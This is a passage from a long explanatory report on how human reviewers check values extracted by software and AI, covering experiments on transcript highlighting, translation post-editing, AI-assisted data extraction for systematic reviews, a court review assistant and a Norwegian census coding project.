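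HL7's guide has a place for Ferreira's name but doesn't specify what a verifier must check, so the hospital would have to decide that itself. Checking that the value is in the right patient's record may matter most, because a correctly read 9.4% in the wrong record could lead a doctor to treat someone for diabetes who doesn't have it.

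## Speech transcripts: experiments on marking doubtful words

Unlike HL7, speech researchers have published experiments on how people respond to marks on transcripts, starting more than twenty years ago. Speech recognition software can give each word a confidence score, and a program can then highlight the words with the lowest scores. Because the researchers know what the speaker said, they can count the errors that readers miss among both the highlighted words and the rest.

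Each word in a transcript is an extracted value, taken from a recording instead of a page. Recognition errors are easy to overlook because they are usually real words. In an example from *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025), a user says "I do recommend your book" and the recogniser returns "I really do command your book group", replacing one word and adding two. The word error rate is the number of wrong, extra and missing words divided by the number of words spoken, so here it is 3/5, or 60%. It was between about 6% and 15% in the experiments below that asked people to find or correct recognition errors.

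Endo, Ward and Terada (2002), in *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, proposed highlighting suspect words and adding a command that moves the cursor to the next one. Their simple experiments suggested that this could be valuable. But a reader who uses the command skips the words in between, including any errors there.

### What underlining gained and lost

*On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) measured both effects. Sixteen people from a university campus each dictated 40 short paragraphs of news text, averaging 20 words. The software then hid the original paragraph and showed what it had recognised. Participants clicked on every error they could find, and the software, which had the correct text, fixed each one at once. For half the paragraphs, the software underlined doubtful words in red,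 with a stronger red for lower confidence. It also left an underlined gap where it detected a possible missing word.

The researchers counted an error as visibly underlined if its confidence score was 0.9 or lower, because the red was almost imperceptible above that. The table shows the share of errors that participants found:

| Errors | Without underlining | With underlining |
|---|---:|---:|
| All errors | 81% | 84% |
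| Score of 0.9 or lower (underlined) | 81% | 92% |
| Score above 0.9 (not underlined) | 82% | 71% |

The overall difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. Underlining didn't make participants faster either. They took 9.7 seconds per paragraph with it and 9.0 without, also not a significant difference.

These averages imply that about 62% of the errors were underlined. Finding 11 percentage points more of the underlined errors raises the overall detection rate by about 7 points, while finding 11 points fewer of the other errors lowers it by about 4. The difference is the small gain in the first row.

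The evidence is strong for the gain (p = 0.001) but weaker for the loss (p = 0.085). If underlining had no effect on unmarked errors, a difference at least as large as this loss would turn up about one time in twelve. Each participant probably saw only about 13 unmarked errors with underlining on, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss or exaggerated a small one. Vertanen and Kristensson think it plausible that participants trusted the underlining and stopped checking the other words. That would fit the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which students overlooked dangers when the system gave no alert.

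Participants clicked on correct words slightly less often with red underlining than without it, although the researchers had worried that they would click on every underlined word just to get rid of the red.

### Six errors marked and four missed

Suppose a transcript has 100 words, 10 of them wrong, and a highlighter marks 12 words. Six of the marked words are errors and six are correct, so four errors remain among the 88 unmarked words. A reader who finds 80% of errors in a transcript without highlighting would find eight of the 10.

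If highlighting raises the detection rate for marked errors to 90%, the reader finds 5.4 of those six on average. The total then depends on how carefully the reader checks the unmarked words:

| Detection rate for unmarked errors | Marked errors found | Unmarked errors found | Total found |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 5.4 | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| 65% | 5.4 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 0% | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |

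In the first row, the reader checks the unmarked words as carefully as before, and highlighting helps. In the second, the reader checks them slightly less carefully, which cancels the benefit. In the last row, the reader checks only the 12 highlighted words instead of all 100, which is tempting if highlighting is meant to save time, but misses nearly half the errors.

In general, let r be the share of errors that the highlighter marks, b the detection rate without highlighting, and m and u the detection rates for marked and unmarked errors with it. Highlighting increases the number of errors found only if

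r(m − b) > (1 − r)(b − u).

If a highlighter marks fewer of the errors, it takes less inattention to cancel the gain. If it marked only 36% of them, a fall in u from 80% to about 74% would be enough.

### Highlighting with newer recognisers

Newer recognisers make fewer mistakes, but their confidence scores still miss many of them. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, ran nine recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings and marked every word whose score fell below a threshold. Depending on the recogniser, 41% to 55% of the marked words were wrong, and the marks covered 36% to 64% of the wrong words. The invented highlighter above, where 50% of the marked words were wrong and the marks covered 60% of the wrong words, would be among the better ones.

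Even these figures overstate how well the marking would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each transcript after comparing the transcript with the correct text, which an organisation with a new recording can't do. The best threshold also averaged 0.55 for one recogniser and 0.94 for another, so a threshold that works with one product may be useless after a change of supplier.

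The figures leave out 7,489 places where a recogniser had dropped a word, because a missing word has no score. Similarly, if software skips a line on an invoice, there is no value to mark, and a reviewer who looks only at marked values won't notice the omission.

Kuhn and colleagues also asked 36 native German speakers to correct three transcripts. Each person corrected one without highlights, one with about 4% of the words highlighted, and one with 13% to 21% highlighted. The researchers warned them that highlighted words could be right and unhighlighted words wrong. On average, participants reduced the word error rate by 47% without highlights, 48% with few and 45% with many. The differences were not significant.

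With few highlights, the odds that a participant would change an error were 2.6 times as high if it was highlighted. With many highlights, there was no reliable difference. This suggests that highlights attract attention only when they are rare. However, the highlighted and unhighlighted errors were different errors, and the words that were hard for the recogniser may also have been the easiest for a person to notice. Vertanen and Kristensson avoided this problem by comparing low-confidence errors with and without underlining.

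The task may also have hidden a benefit of the highlighting. Participants had to make corrections while the recording played and couldn't replay it, so they may have noticed errors they had no time to fix. Someone checking invoices can usually stop and look again. Of the 16 participants who commented on the highlighting, ten found it irritating and seven said they ignored it after a while.

### Warnings without a screen

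Nowrin and Vertanen tested a warning for people who can't look at a screen. They had 48 online participants speak sentences of five to ten words, listen once to a synthetic voice reading back the result, and decide whether it contained an error. The program presented the results in four ways:

| Playback | Correct decisions |
|---|---:|
| Normal speed | 80% |
| All results slowed | 76% |
| Only doubtful results slowed | 85% |
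| Beep before doubtful results | 79% |

The only significant difference was between slowing doubtful results and slowing everything. Slowing the voice also changes how easily people can hear the words, so this difference may not show that selective marks work better than uniform ones. The beep is a better test of marking because it warns the listener without changing the speech, and it did no better than normal playback.

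These percentages include correct results that participants rightly accepted, so they are not detection rates. They also don't show whether participants missed more errors in results that the program hadn't slowed. When people had to locate the errors, they found only 49% of them and 2% of the extra words.

### Highlights in machine translation

Translators who correct machine translations, a job called post-editing, do work much like that of someone checking a transcript. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, provide the best evidence that highlights can help professionals. They planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers and wrong acronyms, in texts translated from English into Italian or Dutch. Twenty-four translators worked on the texts with the English beside them, six without highlights and six with each of three kinds:

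| Source of the highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 44% |
| Earlier corrections by other translators | 65% | 63% |
| Software trained to find errors | 62% | 60% |
| The translation model's own uncertainty | 100% | 60% |

Translators corrected more errors with all three kinds of highlighting, but the correction rate was no higher when every planted error was highlighted than when about a third were not. Perhaps the highlights made translators read the whole text more carefully. Each group had only six people, so some of the difference between groups may also be due to differences between the translators.

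Results were mixed for errors that the software failed to highlight. All six translators working without highlights removed a wrongly added passage, but only three of the six using the trained software did so after it failed to highlight the passage in either language. The same software also missed a wrong acronym, which two of its users corrected, compared with one translator working without highlights.

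Translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without them, while translators into Dutch changed about a third less and concentrated on the highlighted parts. The Dutch result is what we would expect if people assumed unmarked text was correct, but only three translators in each language worked without highlights. Most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, so asking reviewers whether a mark is useful is a poor substitute for counting errors.

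### Marking doubtful values or all unchecked ones

All these highlights mark only the values that the software rates as doubtful. Readers can reasonably conclude that they should check the highlighted values and need not check the rest. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a study of labels on pictures of faces, cites earlier research in which people often treated content without a warning as verified.

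A uniform machine-assisted mark appears on every value that software produced and nobody has confirmed. It means only that a check is still missing. In the table of unpaid invoices, both the Lindqvist and the Osei amounts would have the mark, although only one is wrong. The Harrow Paper amount would be unmarked because a colleague checked it against the paper, whereas an unmarked word in a transcript has only received a high confidence score.

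| | Selective mark | Uniform mark |
|---|---|---|
| Which values have it | those with low confidence scores | all unconfirmed values from software |
| What its absence means | the software gave a high score | a person typed the value, or someone or something confirmed it |
| Main risk | readers neglect unmarked errors | readers get used to the mark |

A uniform mark therefore avoids steering readers away from errors that the software failed to detect, but it doesn't help them decide where to start. If 4% of the marked values are wrong, a reviewer must check an average of 25 to find one error.

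The speech experiments don't test uniform marks, and neither does the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, which had no unlabelled figures. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, came closer to such a test by comparing a general reminder to verify an AI's advice with highlights on the words the model was uncertain about. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, then saw the advice and answered again. The reminder helped people decide when to follow the advice, but only on the logic questions. The highlights had less effect than the reminder. In both tasks, participants had no source document in which to look up the answer.

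### Telling people that a machine did the work

Experiments on computer code and translation test a uniform notice more directly. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three programs containing errors made by the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They told half the participants where the code came from. Those participants fixed 58% of the errors, compared with 45% in the other group (p = 0.04), and reported more effort. This is the clearest evidence that a notice of origin can improve checking, though each group had only 14 people.

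Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals reviewing code that people had written, some of which was labelled as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at a passage when it had the label, but their eyes moved across it in steps of the same length, which the researchers take to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. The study didn't measure whether participants found more faults.

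Twelve of the 32 also said the label changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI tended to concentrate on style, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. If a mark shows only where a value came from, readers have to rely on their own ideas about what machines get wrong.

Telling people that a translation came from a machine has sometimes made no difference to how they checked it, and has even been associated with worse checking. Scansani, Bernardini and colleagues (2019), in *Do translator trainees trust machine translation?*, gave 47 trainees the same machine translation and told about half of them that a person had written it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they changed or how fast they worked. In one sentence with two faults, 58% of those who thought a person had translated it spotted both, compared with 35% of the others. The researchers picked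 that sentence because the groups differed so much on it, so it doesn't represent the whole text.

Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation*, describe a 2020 experiment by Daems and Macken. Professional translators made the most changes to machine translations, and improved them most, when they thought a person had translated the text. Labelling the translations as machine-assisted would have removed that belief. Perhaps the professionals held a colleague's text to a higher standard, or considered machine errors less worth fixing.

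None of these experiments tested putting the same mark on every value extracted from documents. Researchers could test this by giving comparable groups of reviewers the same invoices with no marks, with marks on all the software's values, or with marks on doubtful values only, and counting the errors each group missed. If marking every value raised the share of errors caught from 80% to 85%, the study would need about 900 errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 4% of values were wrong, each group would have to check about 22,500 values, or fewer if the researchers planted extra errors.

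## Data taken from research papers: what reviewers catch and what evidence to show them

Long before software could extract data, medical researchers guarded against errors by having two people extract the same data without seeing each other's answers. Software can now replace one of them, and the other person then often checks the software's values instead of extracting data independently. The number of errors that person catches depends heavily on the evidence shown on the screen.

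### Two people, two forms

A systematic review collects all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and combines their results. Reviewers read each paper and fill in a standard form with facts such as the dose and the number of patients and strokes in each group. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, in *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, used forms with a median of 121 items per study. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, note that reviewers often have to calculate or convert numbers rather than copy them, because papers report them in different ways.

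A single wrong number can distort a review's pooled result. Reviewers often pool studies by weighting each one by 1 divided by the variance of its result, so that precise studies count for more. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) reports a case in which a person recorded a standard deviation of 11.1 as 1.1. The value described how long patients had been ill, so the error did little harm. The same error in an outcome would give the study about 100 times its proper weight, because the variance depends on the square of the standard deviation. The pooled result could still look normal. *GUEST* (2026), guidelines for using generative AI in literature reviews, warns that extraction errors are hard to detect at later stages for this reason.

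Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* sets the rules for one of the best-known collections of medical reviews. At least two people must extract outcome data independently, and they must agree in advance how to settle disagreements. For descriptions of the studies, independent extraction is "highly desirable" but not required.

It takes less work to have one person extract the data and another check it than to have two people extract it independently, but the checker sees the first person's answers. Suppose two people work independently, each gets 10% of values wrong, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be wrong about only 1% of values, and they will rarely write down the same wrong number, so almost every error will show up as a disagreement. If a checker instead reviews the first person's values and overlooks 40% of the errors, 4% of the values will stay wrong without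 being flagged.

The measured advantage of independent extraction is smaller than this. Puljak cites a study by Buscemi and colleagues that found significantly fewer errors with two independent extractors. But in *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), in which 26 pairs of people each extracted data from six papers, the methods came out close together:

| Method | Share of items wrong or missing |
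|---|---:|
| Two independent extractors | 15% |
| One extractor and a checker | 16% |
| One extractor and a checker, with each value linked to its place in the paper | 17% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically reliable, and independent extraction took 46 minutes longer per paper than the method with links.

The alternative to software with a human checker is extraction by people, which also leaves many errors after a second check. In *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), 100 postgraduate students extracted data from drug and non-drug trials. Double-checking reduced the error rate per trial from 60–65% to 40–45%.

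### Claude with a human checker

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, made that comparison in six systematic reviews already under way, covering 63 studies and 9,341 data elements. One team used Anthropic's model Claude to extract the data, and a person checked its values. In the other team, one person extracted the data and another checked it. Adjudicators then compared the two sets without knowing which team had produced which.

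| | Claude and a checker | Two people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Incorrect extractions | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of available data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of supplied data that was right | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The team with Claude made roughly 190 fewer errors and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The difference in major errors (those that could lead to a wrong conclusion) was too small to count as an improvement. These results are still good evidence for the AI-assisted method because the researchers tested it on real work.

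The comparison doesn't show that Claude and a checker match Cochrane's standard for outcome data, because the two people in the other team did not extract independently. The subject of the review may matter more than the extraction method. In Gartlehner's preliminary results, both teams got about 6% of items wrong in a review of mental health programmes for young people, and about 14% or 15% in a review of care for bereaved people.

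More importantly, the trial doesn't show how many of Claude's errors the checkers corrected, because the adjudicators compared finished data. Suppose Claude got 12% of items wrong and the checkers corrected a quarter of those errors. The final error rate would be 9%. It would also be 9% if Claude got 30% wrong and the checkers corrected 70% of those errors, though the checkers would have contributed much more in that case.

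An organisation that wants to copy the method needs to know which case applies. If its model got 20% of items wrong, the first kind of checker would leave 15% wrong and the second kind 6%. The researchers could have settled this by saving Claude's original values and comparing them with both the checkers' versions and the papers.

In an earlier pilot without a checker, Claude made six errors in 160 items from ten published drug trials, just under 4%. But Gartlehner points out that such papers are well written and well reported, so the pilot was probably easier than the six reviews. When the researchers repeated the extraction four weeks later, the error rate was similar, but all but one of the errors were in different places. Comparing the two runs would have exposed most of them, unlike the recurring errors that Kumar found in invoices.

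The adjudicators may also have missed some errors. They went back to the papers when the teams' answers differed, which happened for about 23% of the items, so the same mistake by both teams would not have prompted a check.

### Marking the gaps

Missed data was the most common error in both teams. Fewer than 1% of the values supplied by Claude and its checker were wrong, so most of the 9% must have been missing values. These can't be marked, just as words missing from a transcript can't be.

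The form could mark an empty field with a status such as "software found nothing, unconfirmed". The checker would then have to confirm that the paper doesn't report the number. This takes longer than checking a value, since no single passage proves that the number is absent. Limiting this check to the fields the review needs for its conclusions would keep the work manageable.

### Checking as the main cost

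Later models extract better data, even before anyone checks it. *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* reports that 98.2% of the values the model extracted were correct and that it found 96.6% of the available data. The model took 4.5 minutes per paper, or 64.5 minutes with human verification, compared with about 240 minutes for extraction by hand.

The human check therefore accounted for an hour of those 64.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model by late 2026, but faster or more accurate software can't save much of the remaining time unless people check less or check faster. Many products try to speed up checking by showing a source passage or an explanation beside each value.

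### Three kinds of evidence for the same answers

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, tested how this evidence affects error detection. They recruited 162 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and told all of them that AI had generated the data. Each person read material on three studies of threatened animals and judged 15 extracted answers as correct or incorrect. The answers covered each study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

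On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had created the wrong answers by asking a model for plausible but incorrect ones, then editing them to match the style of the correct answers. For an article about protecting the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct location was Scotland and the incorrect one was Alberta, Canada.

A button beside each answer opened the supporting evidence, which differed between three groups of 54 people:

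- **Full article:** the whole text as a PDF, which participants could search.
- **Passages:** the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer and the name of the field.
- **AI explanation:** a short text in which a model gave reasons for its view of the answer.

The first three columns below come from the study. The last follows from them by a calculation and is approximate.

| Evidence | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Correct decisions | Wrong answers caught |
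|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% |
| Passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 41% |

The calculation works because right answers that people accept count both as accepted and as correct decisions. Subtracting one percentage from the other removes them and leaves only the wrong answers. If d is the detection rate and 30% of answers are wrong, then

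correct decisions − answers accepted = 0.3d − 0.3(1 − d),

so d = 0.5 + (correct decisions − answers accepted) / 0.6. For the AI explanation, this gives 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6, or about 41%.

If 30 of 100 answers were wrong, people given the full article would accept about 8 of the wrong ones, people given passages about 6, and people given an AI explanation about 18. Irons and colleagues found that the explanation group detected significantly fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups.

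The percentage of correct decisions hides most of this, because it differed by only five points between the best and worst groups, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The explanation group made up for its missed errors by rejecting only about one right answer in every 100 answers, compared with 6 for the full-article group and 11 for the passages group. Its poor detection therefore partly reflects a greater readiness to accept any answer. In accounts or medicine, an accepted error usually does far more harm than an unnecessary second look, so a company that compared these methods by overall accuracy and speed might choose the worst one.

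The company would not have noticed the problem from participants' impressions either. All three groups were about equally confident in their decisions, at 4.1 or 4.2 on a five-point scale. The explanation group trusted the AI's answers more than the other groups did, but trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

### The same warning with different results

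Everyone in the experiment by Irons and colleagues knew that AI had produced the answers, yet people shown passages caught about twice as many errors as people shown explanations. Knowing a value's origin did not protect people from a persuasive explanation. Because every group had been told about the AI, the experiment could not measure whether telling them helped. The difference between the two groups was much larger than the gain from such a notice in the code experiment by Tang and colleagues, though the tasks were different.

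For locations and technologies, which are short facts, the kind of evidence made no significant difference to the share of correct decisions. For lists and summaries, people with the full article made significantly more correct decisions than those with an AI explanation. People with passages did slightly worse than those with the full article, but not significantly. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on, which could explain why the passage group rejected so many correct answers.

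The AI explanation was an unusually unfavourable test of a second opinion. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they used the same model that had produced the answers and instructed it to justify the answer it was given. Some of its explanations still pointed out that an answer was wrong, and the researchers kept these. A separate model instructed to look for faults might have helped people more. Neither the passage group nor the explanation group could open the article.

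Other features of the experiment probably made detection look better than it would be in daily work. The researchers excluded articles for which participants had not opened enough of the evidence, but an employee with hundreds of values to confirm may never open any of it. Also, more than a quarter of the answers were wrong, which often reminded participants that errors existed.

The participants were members of the public, all based in the United States, who had no use for the finished data. Irons and colleagues suggest that professionals might be less inclined to accept an AI explanation. But in *EduPanel* (2026), a test of AI software that rates teaching videos, experts caught only 44% of planted errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. Ratings are more open to argument than locations or numbers, so experts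 might do better at checking extracted data.

### The effort of a correction

Reviewers may also let an error through because rejecting it creates work. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who had to type in the right value when rejecting a figure rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. They handled 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for participants who only had to click "incorrect", and there was no difference in a statistical model that allowed for age, attitudes and other factors.

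Requiring reviewers to find a replacement for any value they reject may stop them from rejecting one on a vague suspicion, but it also gives them a reason to let a doubtful one pass. Which effect matters more depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

Where the lost corrections are a problem, Beck and colleagues suggest giving the two jobs to different people. One person would decide whether 12,500.00 matches the Lindqvist Tools invoice and could reject it with one click if it doesn't. A colleague would then enter the right amount, and should preferably read it from the page without seeing the rejected one. They did not test this arrangement, but it needs a second person only for rejected values, which should be a small share of the total.

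They also tested two common ideas for keeping reviewers alert. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because it was worth only 75 pence. The researchers had also expected people to become careless if the AI's first three figures were all right and suspicious if they were all wrong, but performance on the next seven figures was about the same in both cases.

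### Sceptics and enthusiasts

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than these experimental changes did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with less favourable views caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct figures, and they made more correct decisions overall.

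This doesn't mean that an employer should hire sceptics to check its data. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, and when most values are wrong, people who reject more of them have an advantage. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 25% of right values, while an enthusiast catches 65% and wrongly rejects 15%:

| Share of values that are wrong | Sceptic's correct decisions | Enthusiast's correct decisions |
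|---:|---:|---:|
| 57% (as in the experiment) | 75% | 74% |
| 4% | 75% | 84% |

The sceptic still catches more errors in the second row, but also makes many needless rejections. These figures are invented. The researchers did not assign people their attitudes, so some other difference between the groups may also have contributed to the finding. It is more useful as a warning about tests, because a software company's own enthusiastic staff may miss errors in the output that other people would catch.

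### Court files with cited findings

The most favourable evidence for showing reviewers an AI's conclusion comes from court work. If a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment in favour of the company that sued. Someone at the court should first check that the company has supplied the required evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that lawyers at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. Of 188 approved cases the researchers examined, 4% had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment.

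One assistant searches the case files and reports whether each requirement is met. It gives a short explanation with quotations, and the user can open the original page to see the quoted text highlighted. The software first picks out quotations and tables, then checks that they appear in the files and discards any it can't find. The model writes its conclusion only after this check.

The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each. The files averaged about 55 pages, and the students had up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant decided the average requirement correctly 5.3 percentage points more often, a relative gain of 6.0%, and worked 25.9% faster. Both differences were statistically significant.

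The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. For one requirement, concerning the balance of the debt when the original lender wrote it off, the share of correct decisions rose from 86% to 95% with the assistant. Most of this gain came from students rejecting fewer valid cases. The study's figures imply that wrongly rejected cases fell from about 26 to 9, while defective cases caught rose only from 11 to 12 out of 14.

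Another requirement was that the company must not ask for more than it originally claimed. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 defects of this kind, compared with 11 for students working alone, but they also rejected a few more valid cases. For the debtor's address, students with the assistant caught one defect fewer than those working alone. There were too few defective cases to show whether the assistant reliably improves detection.

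Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some on questions that unaided students answered correctly. This shows automation bias, though the benefit of good advice outweighed it. The assistant was wrong on 2% to 13% of decisions, depending on the requirement, compared with 30% of the answers in the CSIRO experiment. Following advice that is usually right improves accuracy even when people check very little of it.

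The two studies also made different comparisons. Everyone in the CSIRO experiment saw an AI's answer, and the groups differed only in the evidence shown. Worledge and colleagues compared people who had an AI's answer, an explanation and quotations with people who had none of these, so their results don't show which part helped. Quotations without the AI's answer might have worked as well or better. They cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting in legal documents cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

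The students were new to this work and had more time per case than court staff do. They also used the assistant for only one session, so they had little chance to become careless. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which should show whether the benefit lasts.

### What to put beside a marked value

Showing reviewers the source passage saves them from searching for it and lets them judge the extracted value themselves. A verdict from a second AI makes that judgment for them, but they have to find and read the passage to check it, so the verdict saves time mainly when they don't check. The second model may also repeat the first one's mistake, particularly if both work from the same faulty scan or unclear instruction.

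The passage has to be wide enough to expose an error of meaning. In an invented drug trial, 19 of the 212 patients assigned to the drug had a stroke. Among the 188 who completed the treatment, 14 did. A review needs the figure for everyone assigned, but the software extracts "14 of 188". A box drawn tightly around that figure would match the extracted value perfectly. The reviewer needs to see something like this:

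| Beside the value | Content |
|---|---|
| Extracted value | 14 of 188, read by software, unconfirmed |
| What the field requires | strokes among all patients assigned to the drug |
| Source | image of the results table, with its title and column headings |
| Link | the full page |

The column heading now contradicts the requirement, and the reviewer can find the right figure in the next column. Gartlehner reports a similar disagreement in the Claude trial, where one team extracted results for everyone assigned to a treatment and the other only for people who followed it. Vague definitions caused some of these disagreements.

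The requirement should probably appear next to the value rather than at the bottom of the screen, where the rules were in the emissions experiment. One short rule for that value's field might work better than a general list, though the researchers didn't compare the two.

The passage the reviewer sees also depends on what the software searches for. A search for "14 of 188" will lead to the wrong column. The CSIRO researchers searched with both the answer and the name of the field, which is better, but a wrong answer still influences the result. A second search using only the field's definition could show the reviewer evidence that the software overlooked.

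The display also shouldn't describe a passage as "supporting evidence", since that is another verdict. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a tool that sorts passages from research papers by the kind of evidence they contain. A doctoral student checked the results and found that about a fifth of the passages classed as direct supporting evidence were only broadly relevant to the claim. With a neutral label such as "page 7, table of results", the reviewer can decide whether the passage supports the claim.

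Source links alone may not make people catch more errors. In the 2019 trial, linking each value to its place in the paper left the error rate about the same and took 20 minutes longer per paper than ordinary checking. The extractors placed those links by hand, which software can now do. Links can't reveal omissions, which the trial also counted as errors. They do let someone else trace a value years later, which is partly why *GUEST* recommends a quotation or page reference for every extracted value.

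A second AI is more useful if the reviewer doesn't see its answer first. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues propose that one person and one AI tool extract the data separately and a second person settle the differences. This keeps the main advantage of Cochrane's rule. The tools they tested invented 4% of the data they extracted, but a person working independently would be very unlikely to invent the same values.

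*Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* supports this arrangement. The software got 81.4% of the data right and people got 86.7%, but whenever both extracted the same information, it was correct. Such agreement is strong evidence only if the person hasn't seen the software's answer. The stored status should therefore show whether a person extracted a value such as "14 of 188" separately or approved it on a screen, for example with the labels "extracted separately by a person, same result" and "approved after viewing the software's value".

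Separate extraction takes a person much longer than checking does. Review teams could reserve separate extraction for outcome data, where Cochrane already requires it, and check the other fields against passages from the paper.

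## The Norwegian census of 1950: measuring what reviewers do

A status such as "approved after viewing the software's value" is only as reliable as the reviewer's checking. An organisation can measure that checking if it keeps the software's original values, the reviewers' decisions and some independent evidence of the right answers. A Norwegian census project kept the original values and the decisions, and collected a little independent evidence.

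### Ninety thousand doubtful codes

After the 1950 census, Norway's statistics office wrote number codes for people's occupations on the census sheets. The Norwegian Historical Data Centre wanted these codes for a register of 9.7 million people who lived in Norway between 1801 and 1964, and it trained a model to read 2.3 million of the codes. *More Efficient Manual Review of Automatically Transcribed Tabular Data* (Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2024) describes how people reviewed the model's doubtful readings.

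The centre would accept an error rate of up to 3%, the limit it applies to human transcribers, and wanted people to review fewer than 100,000 codes. It selected the 82,177 codes for which the model's confidence was below 65%, then added about 16,000 that weren't numbers, weren't on the official list or were too rare to appear in the training data. Some of these went into a pilot and other tests, which left 90,000, or about 4% of all the codes.

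Seven reviewers had a month to check about 13,000 codes each. Their program displayed up to 60 images at a time, grouped by the code the model had assigned. Reviewers typed a new code for each image the model had misread and did nothing to the rest. An image that a reviewer checked and approved therefore looks the same in the record as one the reviewer overlooked.

| Reviewers' decision | Share of the 90,000 codes |
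|---|---:|
| Changed the model's code | 62.8% |
| Left the model's code | 31.9% |
| Added an uncertainty symbol | 4.8% |
| Could not read the code, or made an invalid entry | 0.5% |

Two reviewers checked each of 9,000 images. They gave the same code with no sign of doubt for 86.4% and different codes for 8.9%, and at least one was uncertain about the rest. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that one reviewer per image is enough.

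When two reviewers disagree, at least one is wrong, so a single reviewer must have got at least 4.5% of these images wrong on average. At that rate, about 4,000 of the 90,000 codes would be wrong. That is only about 0.2% of the whole set, so the centre may well be right not to pay for a second review. But the agreement figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because both reviewers saw the model's code, and a misreading that both left alone counts as agreement. One reviewer told the interviewers she was worried about the model's influence on her.

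In 44.9% of the disagreements, one reviewer had kept the model's code and the other had changed it. On each of these roughly 360 images, a reviewer either missed an error or changed a correct code. A third person could have shown which mistake was more common by reading the images without seeing the earlier answers.

The centre also gave each reviewer some of their own images a second time, 179 on average. Three reviewers repeated every answer, and the other four differed on two or three images each. Reviewers were far more consistent with themselves than with each other. Someone who misreads a particular clerk's 3 as a 5 will probably do it again, so this test can reveal careless errors but not misreadings that a reviewer makes consistently.

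### The 2.2 million codes that nobody reviewed

The 62.8% is weak evidence about the remaining codes, since the centre chose the 90,000 because they were doubtful. Pedersen and colleagues take the high correction rate as support for their 65% threshold. It does show that low scores pointed to real errors, but a model can also give high scores to wrong readings.

The evidence for the unreviewed codes comes from an earlier paper, *Lessons Learned Developing and Using a Machine Learning Model*, in which Pedersen, Holsbø and colleagues report 97% accuracy for the codes they accepted automatically. They also found that the mix of occupations matched that in the training data. At 97% accuracy, 2.2 million codes would contain about 66,000 errors, more than the 56,500 the reviewers corrected.

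The matching mix is weak evidence that the model read rare occupations correctly. The 11 most common codes account for 70% of the images, and the other 329 account for the remaining 30%. Among the reviewed images, the model got some of the rarest codes wrong every time, reading 324, for example, as 224, 334, 384 or 534. If it confidently reads a rare code as a common one, no reviewer sees the image, and the common occupation's total hardly changes. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot find these cases.

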